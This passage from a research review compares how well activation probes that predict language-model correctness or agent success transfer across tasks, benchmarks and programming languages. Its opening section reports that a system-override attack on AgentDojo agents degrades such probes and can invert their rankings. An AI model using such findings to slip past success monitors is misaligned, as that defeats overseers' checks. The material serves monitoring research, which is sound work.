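| Model | No attack | Prompt injection | Tool poisoning | System override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
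| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.699 | 0.676 | 0.711 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.695 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.431 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning barely affect the scores. System override lowers all three scores, and for the largest model the probe tends to rank correct calls as more likely to be wrong than incorrect ones. The average entropy of the model's token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that needs no training, scores between 0.71 and 0.82 throughout. It beats the probe in all 12 cells, but only the difference for Qwen2.5-14B under system override is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Bhandari and Lingthep didn't train probes on attacked runs, so the transfer gap, the difference in score between such probes and the transferred ones, is unknown.

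### When earlier steps contain mistakes

Even without an attacker, a probe can go wrong if the agent has already made mistakes. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to recognise correct steps in tool-use tasks, using only histories without errors. They then tested the probes on pairs of histories leading to exactly the same step, one without errors and one with an earlier mistake. Probes on the model's activations performed much worse after a mistake. Performance fell less for probes on its attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones.

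Kim and colleagues suspected that the activations mainly reflect whether a step fits what came before. When the history contains no mistakes, a step that fits is usually correct. After a mistake, a step that fits may continue the error, while the correct step has to contradict it. They built a second test from these cases, and all three of their activation probes scored at or below chance, while the attention probe scored well above chance.

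This test deliberately uses cases where fit and correctness conflict, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary runs. But the problem could matter a lot for transfer, because an agent will probably make more mistakes in an unfamiliar environment. A probe trained where the agent does well would then receive many histories of the kind that cause it to predict wrongly.

### Single tool calls

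Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, transferred probes between two collections of tool calls, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) and Glaive. The probes detect calls with a wrong value, such as an incorrect date in the right format. The models make one call per request and never see the result, so the data doesn't contain agent runs.

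Probes trained and tested on Glaive scored between 0.92 and 0.98. Probes transferred in either direction reached at most about 0.70 to 0.75. The transferred probes did best around the middle of the model, where they scored about 0.10 higher than in the early layers. Silva and colleagues' coding results show a similar pattern.

Transfer between kinds of error was somewhat better. Yeats and colleagues trained probes on one set of error types, such as wrong values and missing parameters, and tested them on another, such as invented tools and wrong data types. The probes scored above 0.75 on many of the models, and 0.05 to 0.10 higher on the largest models than on smaller ones. They take this as a sign that the probes detect incorrectness in general.

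The programming language may explain part of both results. One of the tested models, xLAM-2-8b, gets about 93% of BFCL's Python calls right, but only about 65% of its Java and JavaScript calls. Based on the published accuracies, a predictor that used only whether a call was in Python would have an AUROC of about 0.70 on BFCL. It could detect errors that weren't in its training data, as long as they were also more common in Java and JavaScript. On Glaive, where every call is in Python, it would do no better than chance. The 0.70 is only a rough guide to how much the language matters, because it covers all types of error, while the transfer between datasets involved only wrong values.

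### From constructed examples to live agents

A probe can fail when it is moved from recorded examples to a live agent, even in the same environment. In *Claim Laundering*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) studied small models that choose an agent's next move from a list, such as buying a product or continuing to look. They used phone apps, ALFWorld and WebShop to build examples in which the agent's last step had either worked or silently failed. The probes predict whether that step worked, a narrower question than whether the task will succeed.

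On apps, tasks and shopping requests that the probes hadn't seen, their AUROC was 0.77 to 0.80 on phones and 1.00 in ALFWorld and WebShop. The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because ALFWorld prints "Nothing happens." after a failed action and WebShop shows when an option is still unselected. A classifier that used only the text also scored 1.00 in both, but only 0.59 on phones, where the agent has to work out from a description of the screen whether its tap had any effect. Phone probes also transferred less well from synthetic screens to real ones, scoring only 0.63.

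The researchers then made 30% of live agents' actions fail silently and used the probes to block moves. Without a probe, the WebShop agent succeeded on 8.5% of requests. A probe trained on the constructed WebShop examples blocked 95% of purchases, and success dropped to 2.5%. Training a probe on 480 examples from the agent's own runs raised success to 13.5%. The original probe seems to have failed because the live runs, unlike the constructed examples, contained a written thought at every step and followed different sequences of pages.

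A badly placed threshold could explain why the probe blocked nearly every purchase, so its ranking may have been better than the outcome suggests. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report how often the agents succeeded, but readers can't tell from this whether the threshold or the direction was wrong. In live ALFWorld, the probe trained on constructed examples raised success from 42.5% to 58.2%, the same gain as blocking moves at random. Random blocking worked because 80% of the steps in question had really failed, and trying again was nearly always the right choice.

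### Which pairs researchers have tested

Several studies trained probes in more than one environment but didn't test whether a probe trained in one worked in another. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predicted the success of agents working in a Linux shell, an SQL database and a Python interpreter. Their method averages the activations at the end of each action over the whole run, so it scores finished attempts and doesn't give an early warning. They trained a new probe for each combination of model and environment, and the AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.84 across three models. Ruan and colleagues also trained new probes for each environment.

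The table lists the main pairs. The last column gives the score of a probe trained in the test setting, where one is available.

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC after transfer | AUROC when trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld chores (*Goal-Drift Probes*) | New ALFWorld task types | 0.99 | Not given |
| ALFWorld chores (*Goal-Drift Probes*) | Separate ALFWorld split | 0.88–0.90 | Not given |
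| SWE-bench Verified or Pro, correctness (Silva and colleagues) | The other benchmark | 0.62–0.78 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs (Bhandari and Lingthep) | AgentDojo runs under attack | 0.43–0.73 | Not given |
| BFCL or Glaive, single calls (Yeats and colleagues) | The other dataset | At most 0.70–0.75 | 0.92–0.98 on Glaive |
| Synthetic phone screens (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | Real phone screens | 0.63 | 0.77–0.80 |
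| Shell, SQL or Python (Mammen and colleagues) | One of the others | Not tested | 0.65–0.84 |
| Phones, ALFWorld or WebShop (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | One of the others | Not tested | 0.77–1.00 |
| Coding | Web tasks | No known test | |
| Web tasks | Tool use | No known test | |
| Mathematics | Agent tasks | No known test | |

Predictors that don't use activations have transferred further. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts success from the probabilities of the tokens an agent writes, a method that, according to the abstract, works across domains without retraining. A version intended for agents in general was the best calibrated of the methods compared on GAIA, a benchmark outside its training domains. However, a predictor can be well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the agent succeeds, without being good at ranking successful runs above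 failed ones. The result also doesn't show that a direction in the activations would transfer.

Another experiment by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues comes closest to testing transfer between very different environments. They fine-tuned one of their models on phone examples to stop it from declaring tasks complete after a failed step. On unfamiliar phone apps, when the agent's record falsely claimed success, the rate of these errors fell from 91% to 47%. The rate went from 90% to 91% in ALFWorld and stayed at 100% in WebShop. When the researchers trained the model on enough examples from all three environments, it kept its improvement on phones and made almost no such errors in the other two.

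The fine-tuned model seems to have learned the signs of failure on a phone, rather than to check its records against what it observes. But fine-tuning changes how the model uses its activations, so a probe on the original model might still transfer. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues could test this with the data they have, by applying the phone probe to the ALFWorld and WebShop examples. They recorded the same model's activations in all three environments, at the point where it gives its answer, and labelled them all by whether the last step worked.

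## Transfer between factual, mathematical and coding questions

Researchers have tested whether probes transfer between less similar subjects with single questions than with agent runs. A model can answer thousands of trivia and maths questions with modest compute, and a program can mark most of the answers, so it is easy to train a probe on one subject and test it on another. Azizian and colleagues, for example, tested probes across seven datasets.

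These tests can show whether a direction learned from one kind of question predicts success on another, but not whether it would follow an agent's progress, because the model takes no actions and gets no results back. The answer to a trivia question may be a single word, and producing it involves nothing like an agent finding out at step 30 that its edit broke a test.

### Forecasts and checks

Researchers can use a probe to forecast success at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, or to check the answer after the model has written some or all of it.

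If a model answers the same question ten times, its activations at the end of the question are the same each time. A forecast uses only those activations, so it gives all ten attempts the same score, and its within-question AUROC is always 0.5. Any signal it detects is therefore about the question's difficulty. A check can score the attempts differently because the answers differ, though it may still rely mostly on how hard the question is.

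For an agent, a forecast corresponds to a probe applied before the first action, and a check corresponds to a probe applied after the agent has done some work. A forecast that transfers well would help an operator choose which tasks to attempt in a new environment, but its transfer is not evidence that a check would spot a run that has gone wrong.

### From trivia to other facts and to maths

The broadest test of forecasts comes from Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*. They used six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and a very simple probe. For each model, they averaged the activations for trivia questions it got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference as the probe direction:

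$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

They chose the layer using 10,000 trivia questions reserved for this, so the other datasets did not influence the choice. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on the same trivia, using a separate model's numerical summary of each question. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text classifier trained on trivia |
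|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic ("What is 5 plus 2?") | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K school maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The text classifier usually did better on trivia, but the probe transferred much better to questions about people, cities and simple arithmetic. Neither worked well on GSM8K, where the text classifier was slightly better for four of the six models.

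A probe's threshold could fail to transfer even when its AUROC was good. For Ministral 8B, the trivia probe had an AUROC of 0.840 on city questions but an accuracy of only 50.0%, against 77.4% for a probe trained on city questions. If these are balanced accuracies, as they appear to be, the trivia probe put almost every city question on the same side of its threshold. On GSM8K, the transferred probes had accuracies of 50.0% to 50.3%, against 65% to 67% for probes trained on GSM8K. So the activations contained some information about success on GSM8K, but the trivia direction missed most of it.

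In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' experiments, the trivia probe predicted success on simple arithmetic about as well as on trivia. This counts against their suggestion that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness separately. Transfer seems to be harder from questions with a short, direct solution to problems that take several steps. More training data didn't raise the probe's GSM8K score, which stayed near chance at every training set size, although on the other datasets a few thousand trivia questions were enough to match the full training set.

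The way the models answered may also have contributed. They solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the GSM8K problems, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, solved 69% in Lugoloobi and colleagues' experiments. The prompts probably led the larger models to answer at once instead of writing out their working. Forecasts might transfer differently if the models were allowed to reason.

The probes may have transferred between factual datasets because they detected whether a name was familiar. For one model, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while questions that models answered with "I don't know" had especially low scores. Name familiarity would help with questions about cities and people, but not with a word problem about someone selling clips to her friends. It wouldn't explain the result on simple arithmetic, though larger or less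 common numbers might play a similar role there.

### Forecasts trained on maths and code

Probes predict success on GSM8K better when they are trained on maths questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, to predict whether the most common of a model's five answers would be right. They then applied each probe to the other dataset.

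| Model | GSM8K: trained there | GSM8K: trained on MATH | MATH: trained there | MATH: trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.727 | 0.844 | 0.796 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.841 | 0.760 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.767 | 0.720 | 0.846 | 0.794 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.640 | 0.515 | 0.739 | 0.589 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 0.761 | 0.710 | 0.845 | 0.662 |
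| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.629 | 0.725 | 0.850 | 0.540 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.686 | 0.692 | 0.860 | 0.656 |

For the first three models, which don't use extended reasoning, the transfer gap is between 0.03 and 0.08. For the others, the gap from GSM8K to MATH is between 0.15 and 0.31. A strong model fails few GSM8K problems, so a probe trained on them sees few examples of failure. This can't fully explain the larger gaps, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B and gpt-oss-20b on high reasoning both solve about 94% of GSM8K problems, yet the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B transfers well.

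Transfer scores on AIME, a much harder competition, mean little because the test had only 30 problems. For example, the GSM8K probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on AIME, but the model solved only one problem.

#### Human difficulty and model difficulty

A probe could forecast success by detecting how hard a problem is for people, which isn't the same as how hard it is for the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared the two on American school competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results. They trained one probe to predict these ratings and another to predict how often the model succeeded, and measured each with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relationship.

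The probes predicted human difficulty well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across all models and settings. They predicted the models' own success rates less well. The correlation was 0.64 for the two Qwen maths models, and for gpt-oss-20b it fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The model also wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

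Human difficulty is easy to find in the activations, so a probe trained where human and model difficulty agree could learn human difficulty and then transfer poorly to questions where they differ. The two will probably agree less often as models come to solve problems that people find hard.

#### How much reasoning weakens the forecast

The paper's main result for extended reasoning is that average AUROC fell from 0.78 on low reasoning to 0.64 on high. Most of that fall comes from the 30 AIME problems, where AUROC fell from 0.731 to 0.375. The model failed only two of those problems on high reasoning, so the 0.375 depends on where the probe happened to rank those two. On GSM8K, AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.680. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, it was 0.848 on low and 0.855 on high.

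The same two failures also affect Lugoloobi and colleagues' claim that the signal is still there in a nonlinear form. Their evidence is that a small neural network, used in place of the linear probe, raised the average on high reasoning to 0.76. But the network did worse than the linear probe on both MATH and GSM8K, and the whole improvement came from AIME.

The weakening is at least partly real, though. On the school competition, which had nearly 3,000 test problems, the AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.735 and then to 0.691. Extended reasoning seems to make success harder to predict on some kinds of problem but not others.

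For code, the researchers trained separate probes on LiveCodeBench to predict whether at least one of five programs would pass. The AUROCs were 0.90 and 0.91 for two small coding models, 0.81 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 0.67 to 0.71 for gpt-oss-20b. A classifier based on the words in the question came close for the small models (0.84 and 0.86) and slightly beat the probe for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers didn't test transfer between maths and code.

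### Checks on answers during reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer, reconsider it and try again, so one attempt can contain many answers. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the written reasoning at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model mark the answer at the end of each piece, and trained a probe on the activation at that piece's last token. They used either a linear probe or a small neural network, depending on which did better in training.

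They used three maths datasets and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. The table gives the AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The test set's own training data | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes transfer between maths datasets but not reliably between maths and logic. The transfer gaps suggest a less sharp division. The gap is 0.04 to 0.11 from maths to logic, and 0.11 from GSM8K to AIME, which are both maths datasets. Scores on logic are low mainly because even a probe trained on logic reaches only 0.67. That probe scores higher on all three maths datasets than on logic.

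Results were similar for the other five models tested, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.91 from logic to maths and 0.60 to 0.76 from maths to logic. The transfer gaps for those models are unreliable because the tables list the same home scores for every model. For example, the tables imply a home score of about 0.80 on AIME for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but the text reports a score above 0.9.

The probabilities transferred less well than the rankings. On AIME, the two maths probes' probabilities were off by an average of 0.25 and 0.28, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. One likely reason is that 77% of the intermediate answers in the MATH training data were right, but only 35% of those in AIME. A probe trained on mostly right answers will be overconfident on AIME even if it ranks the answers well. Overconfidence would matter if the probe were used as Zhang and colleagues intend, to stop the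 model once the predicted probability is high enough. Within MATH, stopping at a probability of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%.

None of these AUROCs compares right and wrong answers to the same problem, so the probes could transfer partly because they detect how hard a problem is. They also seem to pick up something besides difficulty as the model nears an answer. In a test on MATH, probe accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning, 69% halfway through and 74% just before the end, compared with a peak of 79%.

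### Choosing among solutions to the same problem

A check that has to choose the best of several solutions to one problem gets no help from difficulty. Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained such a check on the activations at the end of each reasoning step. It is a small Transformer with about two million parameters, so it is far more complex than a linear probe. Its training compares right and wrong solutions to the same problem. If the right one gets a score of $s_i$ and the wrong one $s_j$, the loss is

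$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\right)$$

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the right solution's score rises further above the other. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the loss, so the network can't reduce it by learning which problems are hard.

On new GSM8K problems with solutions written by Qwen3-1.7B, the check had a within-problem AUROC of 0.714. A text-only version of similar size scored 0.519, but it had to learn language from a small set of maths solutions, so a better text model might score much higher. When the Qwen3 models wrote out long reasoning before a final answer, the check worked better on the final answer alone. On MATH problems, this raised the within-problem AUROC from 0.669 to 0.736 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 0.672 to 0.884 for the 4-billion one. Li and Zhu suggest that activations in the middle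 of the reasoning may reflect a mistake that the model later corrects. A success probe could have the same problem when an agent recovers from a bad step.

To test transfer, they trained the check on GSM8K or MATH and used it to choose among eight solutions to each problem in OlympiadBench, which has much harder problems. For all four sizes of Qwen3, it chose correct solutions more often than a text-only checker with 55 million parameters and almost as often as one with seven billion. It still chose a wrong solution to many problems for which at least one of the eight was correct.

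This is fairly good evidence that run-level information can transfer between maths datasets, at least when the check is nonlinear. The result isn't directly comparable with those for the probes above, because Li and Zhu report the accuracy of the chosen solutions, which depends on how often the model solves each problem as well as on the check. For example, if six of the eight solutions are right, a random choice succeeds 75% of the time.

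### A right program and a right verdict

With code, a check can target either the program's correctness or the correctness of the model's verdict on it. Campos and colleagues asked each model whether a program it had written was correct, and took its yes-or-no answer as the verdict. The program is correct if it passes its tests, and the verdict is correct if it agrees with the test result. So when a model rejects a broken program, the program is wrong but the verdict is right.

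The section on transfer tests showed that probes lost more performance from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench when predicting verdicts than when predicting programs. Campos and colleagues also tested a smaller change, from one programming language to another. They used 454 competition problems with versions in Python, C++ and Java, and kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. The table gives the average AUROC for probes trained and tested on the same language, across the three languages, and for probes trained on one language and tested on another, across the six possible pairings.

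| Target | Predictor | Qwen3-Coder-30B, home | Qwen3-Coder-30B, moved | gpt-oss-20b, home | gpt-oss-20b, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Linear probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| Program | Model's probability of "yes" | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Verdict | Linear probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Verdict | Model's confidence in its verdict | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |

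Performance drops by 0.09 to 0.17 for the probes but hardly at all for the model's own probabilities, since these need no labelled training examples. As a result, for gpt-oss-20b, the program probe is no better in a new language than asking the model.

#### Why verdict probes fail between benchmarks

The verdict probes scored only 0.48 to 0.52 when transferred between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, in either direction. Judging by the published pass and acceptance rates, this may be because the probes mostly detect which verdict the model gave.

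On LiveCodeBench, about 80% of gpt-oss-20b's programs pass, but the model accepts only 45%. Because it accepts so few, its acceptances are right about 89% of the time and its rejections only 27%. Simply predicting that acceptances are right and rejections are wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.81, and the probe scored 0.829. On BigCodeBench, the model accepts roughly as many programs as pass, and its acceptances are right 59% of the time and its rejections 64%. The same rule would score about 0.48 there, as did the transferred probe.

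On BigCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder is instead too lenient. It accepts 72% of its programs when only 40% pass, so its rejections are much more reliable than its acceptances. A predictor that trusted only rejections would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on BigCodeBench and 0.49 on LiveCodeBench. The probe trained on BigCodeBench scored 0.639 and 0.516, respectively. A probe for an agent's judgement of its own work could fail in the same way if the agent were too strict in one environment and too lenient in another.

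One method avoided part of this problem. Campos and colleagues looked for a small part of the activation, six numbers, that controlled the model's verdict. When they copied these numbers from one program's activation into another's, the model's answer changed to match. They then trained a probe on the six numbers and scored each verdict, yes or no, by how clear it was. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC fell only from 0.758 to 0.728 in a new language, and it was 0.695 when the probe was trained on BigCodeBench and tested on LiveCodeBench. Six-number parts chosen at random did much worse. But the method gave no clear advantage for gpt-oss-20b, and for Qwen3-Coder it scored only 0.485 when trained on LiveCodeBench and tested on BigCodeBench.

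#### Checks that are mostly forecasts

A probe applied after a program is written can still depend mostly on the problem. Campos and colleagues tested this by comparing program-correctness probes at the end of the problem, before any code existed, with probes at the last token of the code. For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC was 0.891 before the code and 0.895 after it. Among programs for the same problem, the later probe's AUROC was only 0.620.

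For gpt-oss-20b, the probe's AUROC was 0.720 before the model wrote its code and 0.864 afterward. In a new programming language, the later probe's within-problem AUROC fell from 0.781 to 0.623, so most of what it had gained from the code was specific to the original language. The earlier probe, which started lower, fell only from an AUROC of 0.720 to 0.669. Qwen3-Coder didn't show the same loss. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.627 in the new language, but it was already weak in the original one.

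### Layer, instructions and number of steps

The studies so far compare datasets that differ in many ways at once. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) changed one thing at a time in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They gave models true and false statements and trained linear probes to identify which were true. This tests whether a model represents the truth of a statement, not whether it will succeed at a task, but the probes and the transfer test are otherwise similar. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

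Whether a probe transfers can depend on its layer. Probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they had an AUROC of about zero on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The early layers seem to represent something like whether the city and country match, and a match makes a positive statement true but a negated one false. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of statement. Choosing a layer by its score on the original statements could therefore easily produce a probe that gets negated statements backwards.

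Instructions also affected the probes' accuracy. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained without the question became much less accurate at some layers. Probes for arithmetic lost less accuracy than probes for facts. Including the question in both training and testing sometimes improved transfer. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the question, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it. Agents in different environments nearly always have different instructions, so a probe could lose accuracy in a new environment because of the instructions alone.

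The number of steps affected transfer the most. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on facts about cities, despite the change of subject. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the information was present. The model may well represent the result of counting five cities differently from the result of comparing two directly. The longer statements may also have caused the drop, as Poulis and colleagues acknowledge.

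Probes trained on two-step sums likewise scored below 0.65 on three-step sums. That result is less informative, because in one version of the test even a probe trained on three-step sums reached only 0.59. The model had to judge each statement without writing anything down, so it may not have worked out the answer.

### How transfer changes with distance

The table lists the main results roughly in order of how much the test subject differs from the training subject, starting with the most similar. All the probes are linear except some of Zhang and colleagues', which are small networks. In the three trivia rows, the last column gives accuracy, not AUROC, for probes trained on the test subject.

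| Trained and tested on | Type | AUROC after transfer | AUROC when trained there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities: lists of two to lists of five (Poulis and colleagues) | Truth of a statement | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Code: one programming language to another (Campos and colleagues) | Check on the program | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.88 |
| Code: LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench or back (Campos and colleagues) | Check on the program | 0.58–0.70 | 0.65–0.84 |
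| Code: LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench or back (Campos and colleagues) | Check on the verdict | 0.48–0.52 | 0.51–0.83 |
| Maths: GSM8K to MATH or back (Lugoloobi and colleagues) | Forecast | 0.52–0.80 | 0.63–0.86 |
| Maths: GSM8K to MATH or back (Zhang and colleagues, Llama-8B) | Check | 0.80–0.83 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Trivia to other facts (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Forecast | 0.59–0.88 | Accuracy 64–81% |
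| Logic to maths (Zhang and colleagues, Llama-8B) | Check | 0.74–0.81 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Maths to logic (Zhang and colleagues, Llama-8B) | Check | 0.56–0.63 | 0.67 |
| Trivia to simple arithmetic (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Forecast | 0.78–0.86 | Accuracy 83–96% |
| Trivia to GSM8K (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | Forecast | 0.50–0.60 | Accuracy 65–67% |

The scores in the table do not fall steadily as the change of subject grows. Some of the best transfer is from trivia to arithmetic, and some of the worst is between two sets of Python programs or between lists of different lengths. Whether the model succeeds or fails for similar reasons in both settings seems to be a better predictor of transfer. A model can recall a birth year or add two small numbers without intermediate results, but it needs them for a word problem or a long list. The verdict probes failed to transfer between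 benchmarks because the model's typical mistake had changed, even though the question it was answering had not.

This interpretation rests on a handful of studies that differ in their models, probes and targets. The negative result on GSM8K might have been different if the models had written out their working. None of the studies tested transfer between code and another subject, so the table has no row for it.

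## Whether probe directions from different tasks coincide

A linear probe is a list of weights, so researchers can compare two probes directly instead of testing one on the other's data. If a model represents success the same way across tasks, we might expect probes trained on different tasks to have similar weights. Studies of question answering mostly find that the weights differ. That difference alone doesn't show that each task has its own representation of correctness, as some of them conclude, because two probes can detect the same signal and still point in very different directions.

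### Cosine similarity and transfer in the simplest case

The usual measure of agreement between two probe directions $w_A$ and $w_B$ is their cosine similarity:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{w_A \cdot w_B}{\lVert w_A\rVert\,\lVert w_B\rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the directions, and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of $w$, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

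The link to transfer is easy to derive if the noise is equal in every dimension and uncorrelated between dimensions. Suppose that in environment B, the activations of successful and failed runs form two round clouds with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that their centres are a distance $d$ apart. The best probe for B points from the centre of the failures to the centre of the successes. A probe from environment A, at an angle $\theta$ to that line, captures only part of the gap, $d\cos\theta$, while the noise in its scores is still 1. The difference between the scores of a random success and a random failure therefore has a mean of $d\cos\theta$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

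$$\text{AUROC}_{A \to B} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. For $d = 2$:

| Cosine with B's own probe | AUROC in B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.16 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.24 |

In this idealised case, the cosine and B's own AUROC fully determine how well the probe transfers. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the formula badly wrong.

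### Seven sets of questions

Azizian and colleagues made the best-known case that different tasks have separate probe directions. Their probes predict whether a finished answer is correct. For their main results, they used the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B at the token that ends the answer. They found similar results with two other models, an earlier layer, and the token before the final one.

The seven datasets cover general knowledge (NQ and SimpleQA), questions with an accompanying passage (TriviaQA and SQuAD), biology (BioASQ), simple arithmetic (SVAMP) and maths word problems (GSM8K). In the transfer matrix, probes trained on TriviaQA, NQ or SimpleQA worked fairly well on the other two. Probes lost a lot of accuracy in most other pairings, and transfer was poor between the biology or maths datasets and the rest.

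The cosines follow a similar pattern. Most are below 0.5, but the cosine between the TriviaQA and NQ probes, which transfer well to each other, is above 0.7. Across the 42 transfer cells, the cosine correlates at 0.59 with the transferred probe's AUROC relative to that of the target's own probe, so it accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. It can't explain why transfer might be better from A to B than from B to A, because it is the same in both directions.

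They also trained sparse probes, which penalize the absolute values of the weights, $\lambda\sum_i |w_i|$, instead of their squares. This sets most weights to exactly zero, and the positions of the nonzero weights are the probe's support. The sparse probes predicted correctness as well as the ordinary ones, but most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of their supports. The probes for TriviaQA and NQ shared more than 30%.

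Disjoint supports are weaker evidence than they seem, because activations contain a lot of redundancy. Suppose two positions carry the same success signal. A sparse probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the data could cause training to select the first position in one task and the second in another. The probes would then be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which have a cosine of zero, yet each would transfer perfectly to the other task.

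#### Mixing the training data

A probe trained on one dataset may learn cues that work only there, so Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh. These probes still did much worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The nonlinear mixture of probes did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets.

They then tried to build the missing direction out of the other six:

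$$w = \alpha_1 w_1 + \alpha_2 w_2 + \dots + \alpha_6 w_6$$

This time the experiment used labels from the seventh dataset, but only to choose the six numbers $\alpha_i$. The resulting probe again did worse than an unrestricted one, so the best direction for the seventh dataset lies at least partly outside the span of the other six datasets' directions.

A single probe trained on all seven datasets together worked almost as well as a separate probe for each. Adding up the seven separate probes worked about as well as joint training. Azizian and colleagues take this as further evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because overlapping probes would interfere with each other when added. But if all seven probes were identical, their sum would point in the same direction and work just as well.

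The result is hard to reconcile with perpendicular directions and equal noise. The sum of seven perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{7} = 0.38$ with each of them, so by the formula above, an AUROC of 0.92 would drop to 0.70. The observed loss was small, so either the directions overlap, or the activations for each dataset vary little along the other datasets' directions, or both.

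### Directions from 50 questions

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared directions without training a classifier. They gave a model a question with each of its possible answers and subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. They averaged this difference over about 50 questions to get the direction. They did this for ARC-Challenge (school science), high-school biology questions from the MMLU benchmark, and TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions.

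In five models with one to eight billion parameters, probe directions from different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular. The main exceptions were Qwen-2.5-7B, with a cosine of 0.31 between the science and biology directions, and Gemma-2-2B, with 0.30 between science and TruthfulQA and 0.25 between science and biology. No cosine was above about 0.31, and all three for Llama-3.1-8B were at most 0.10.

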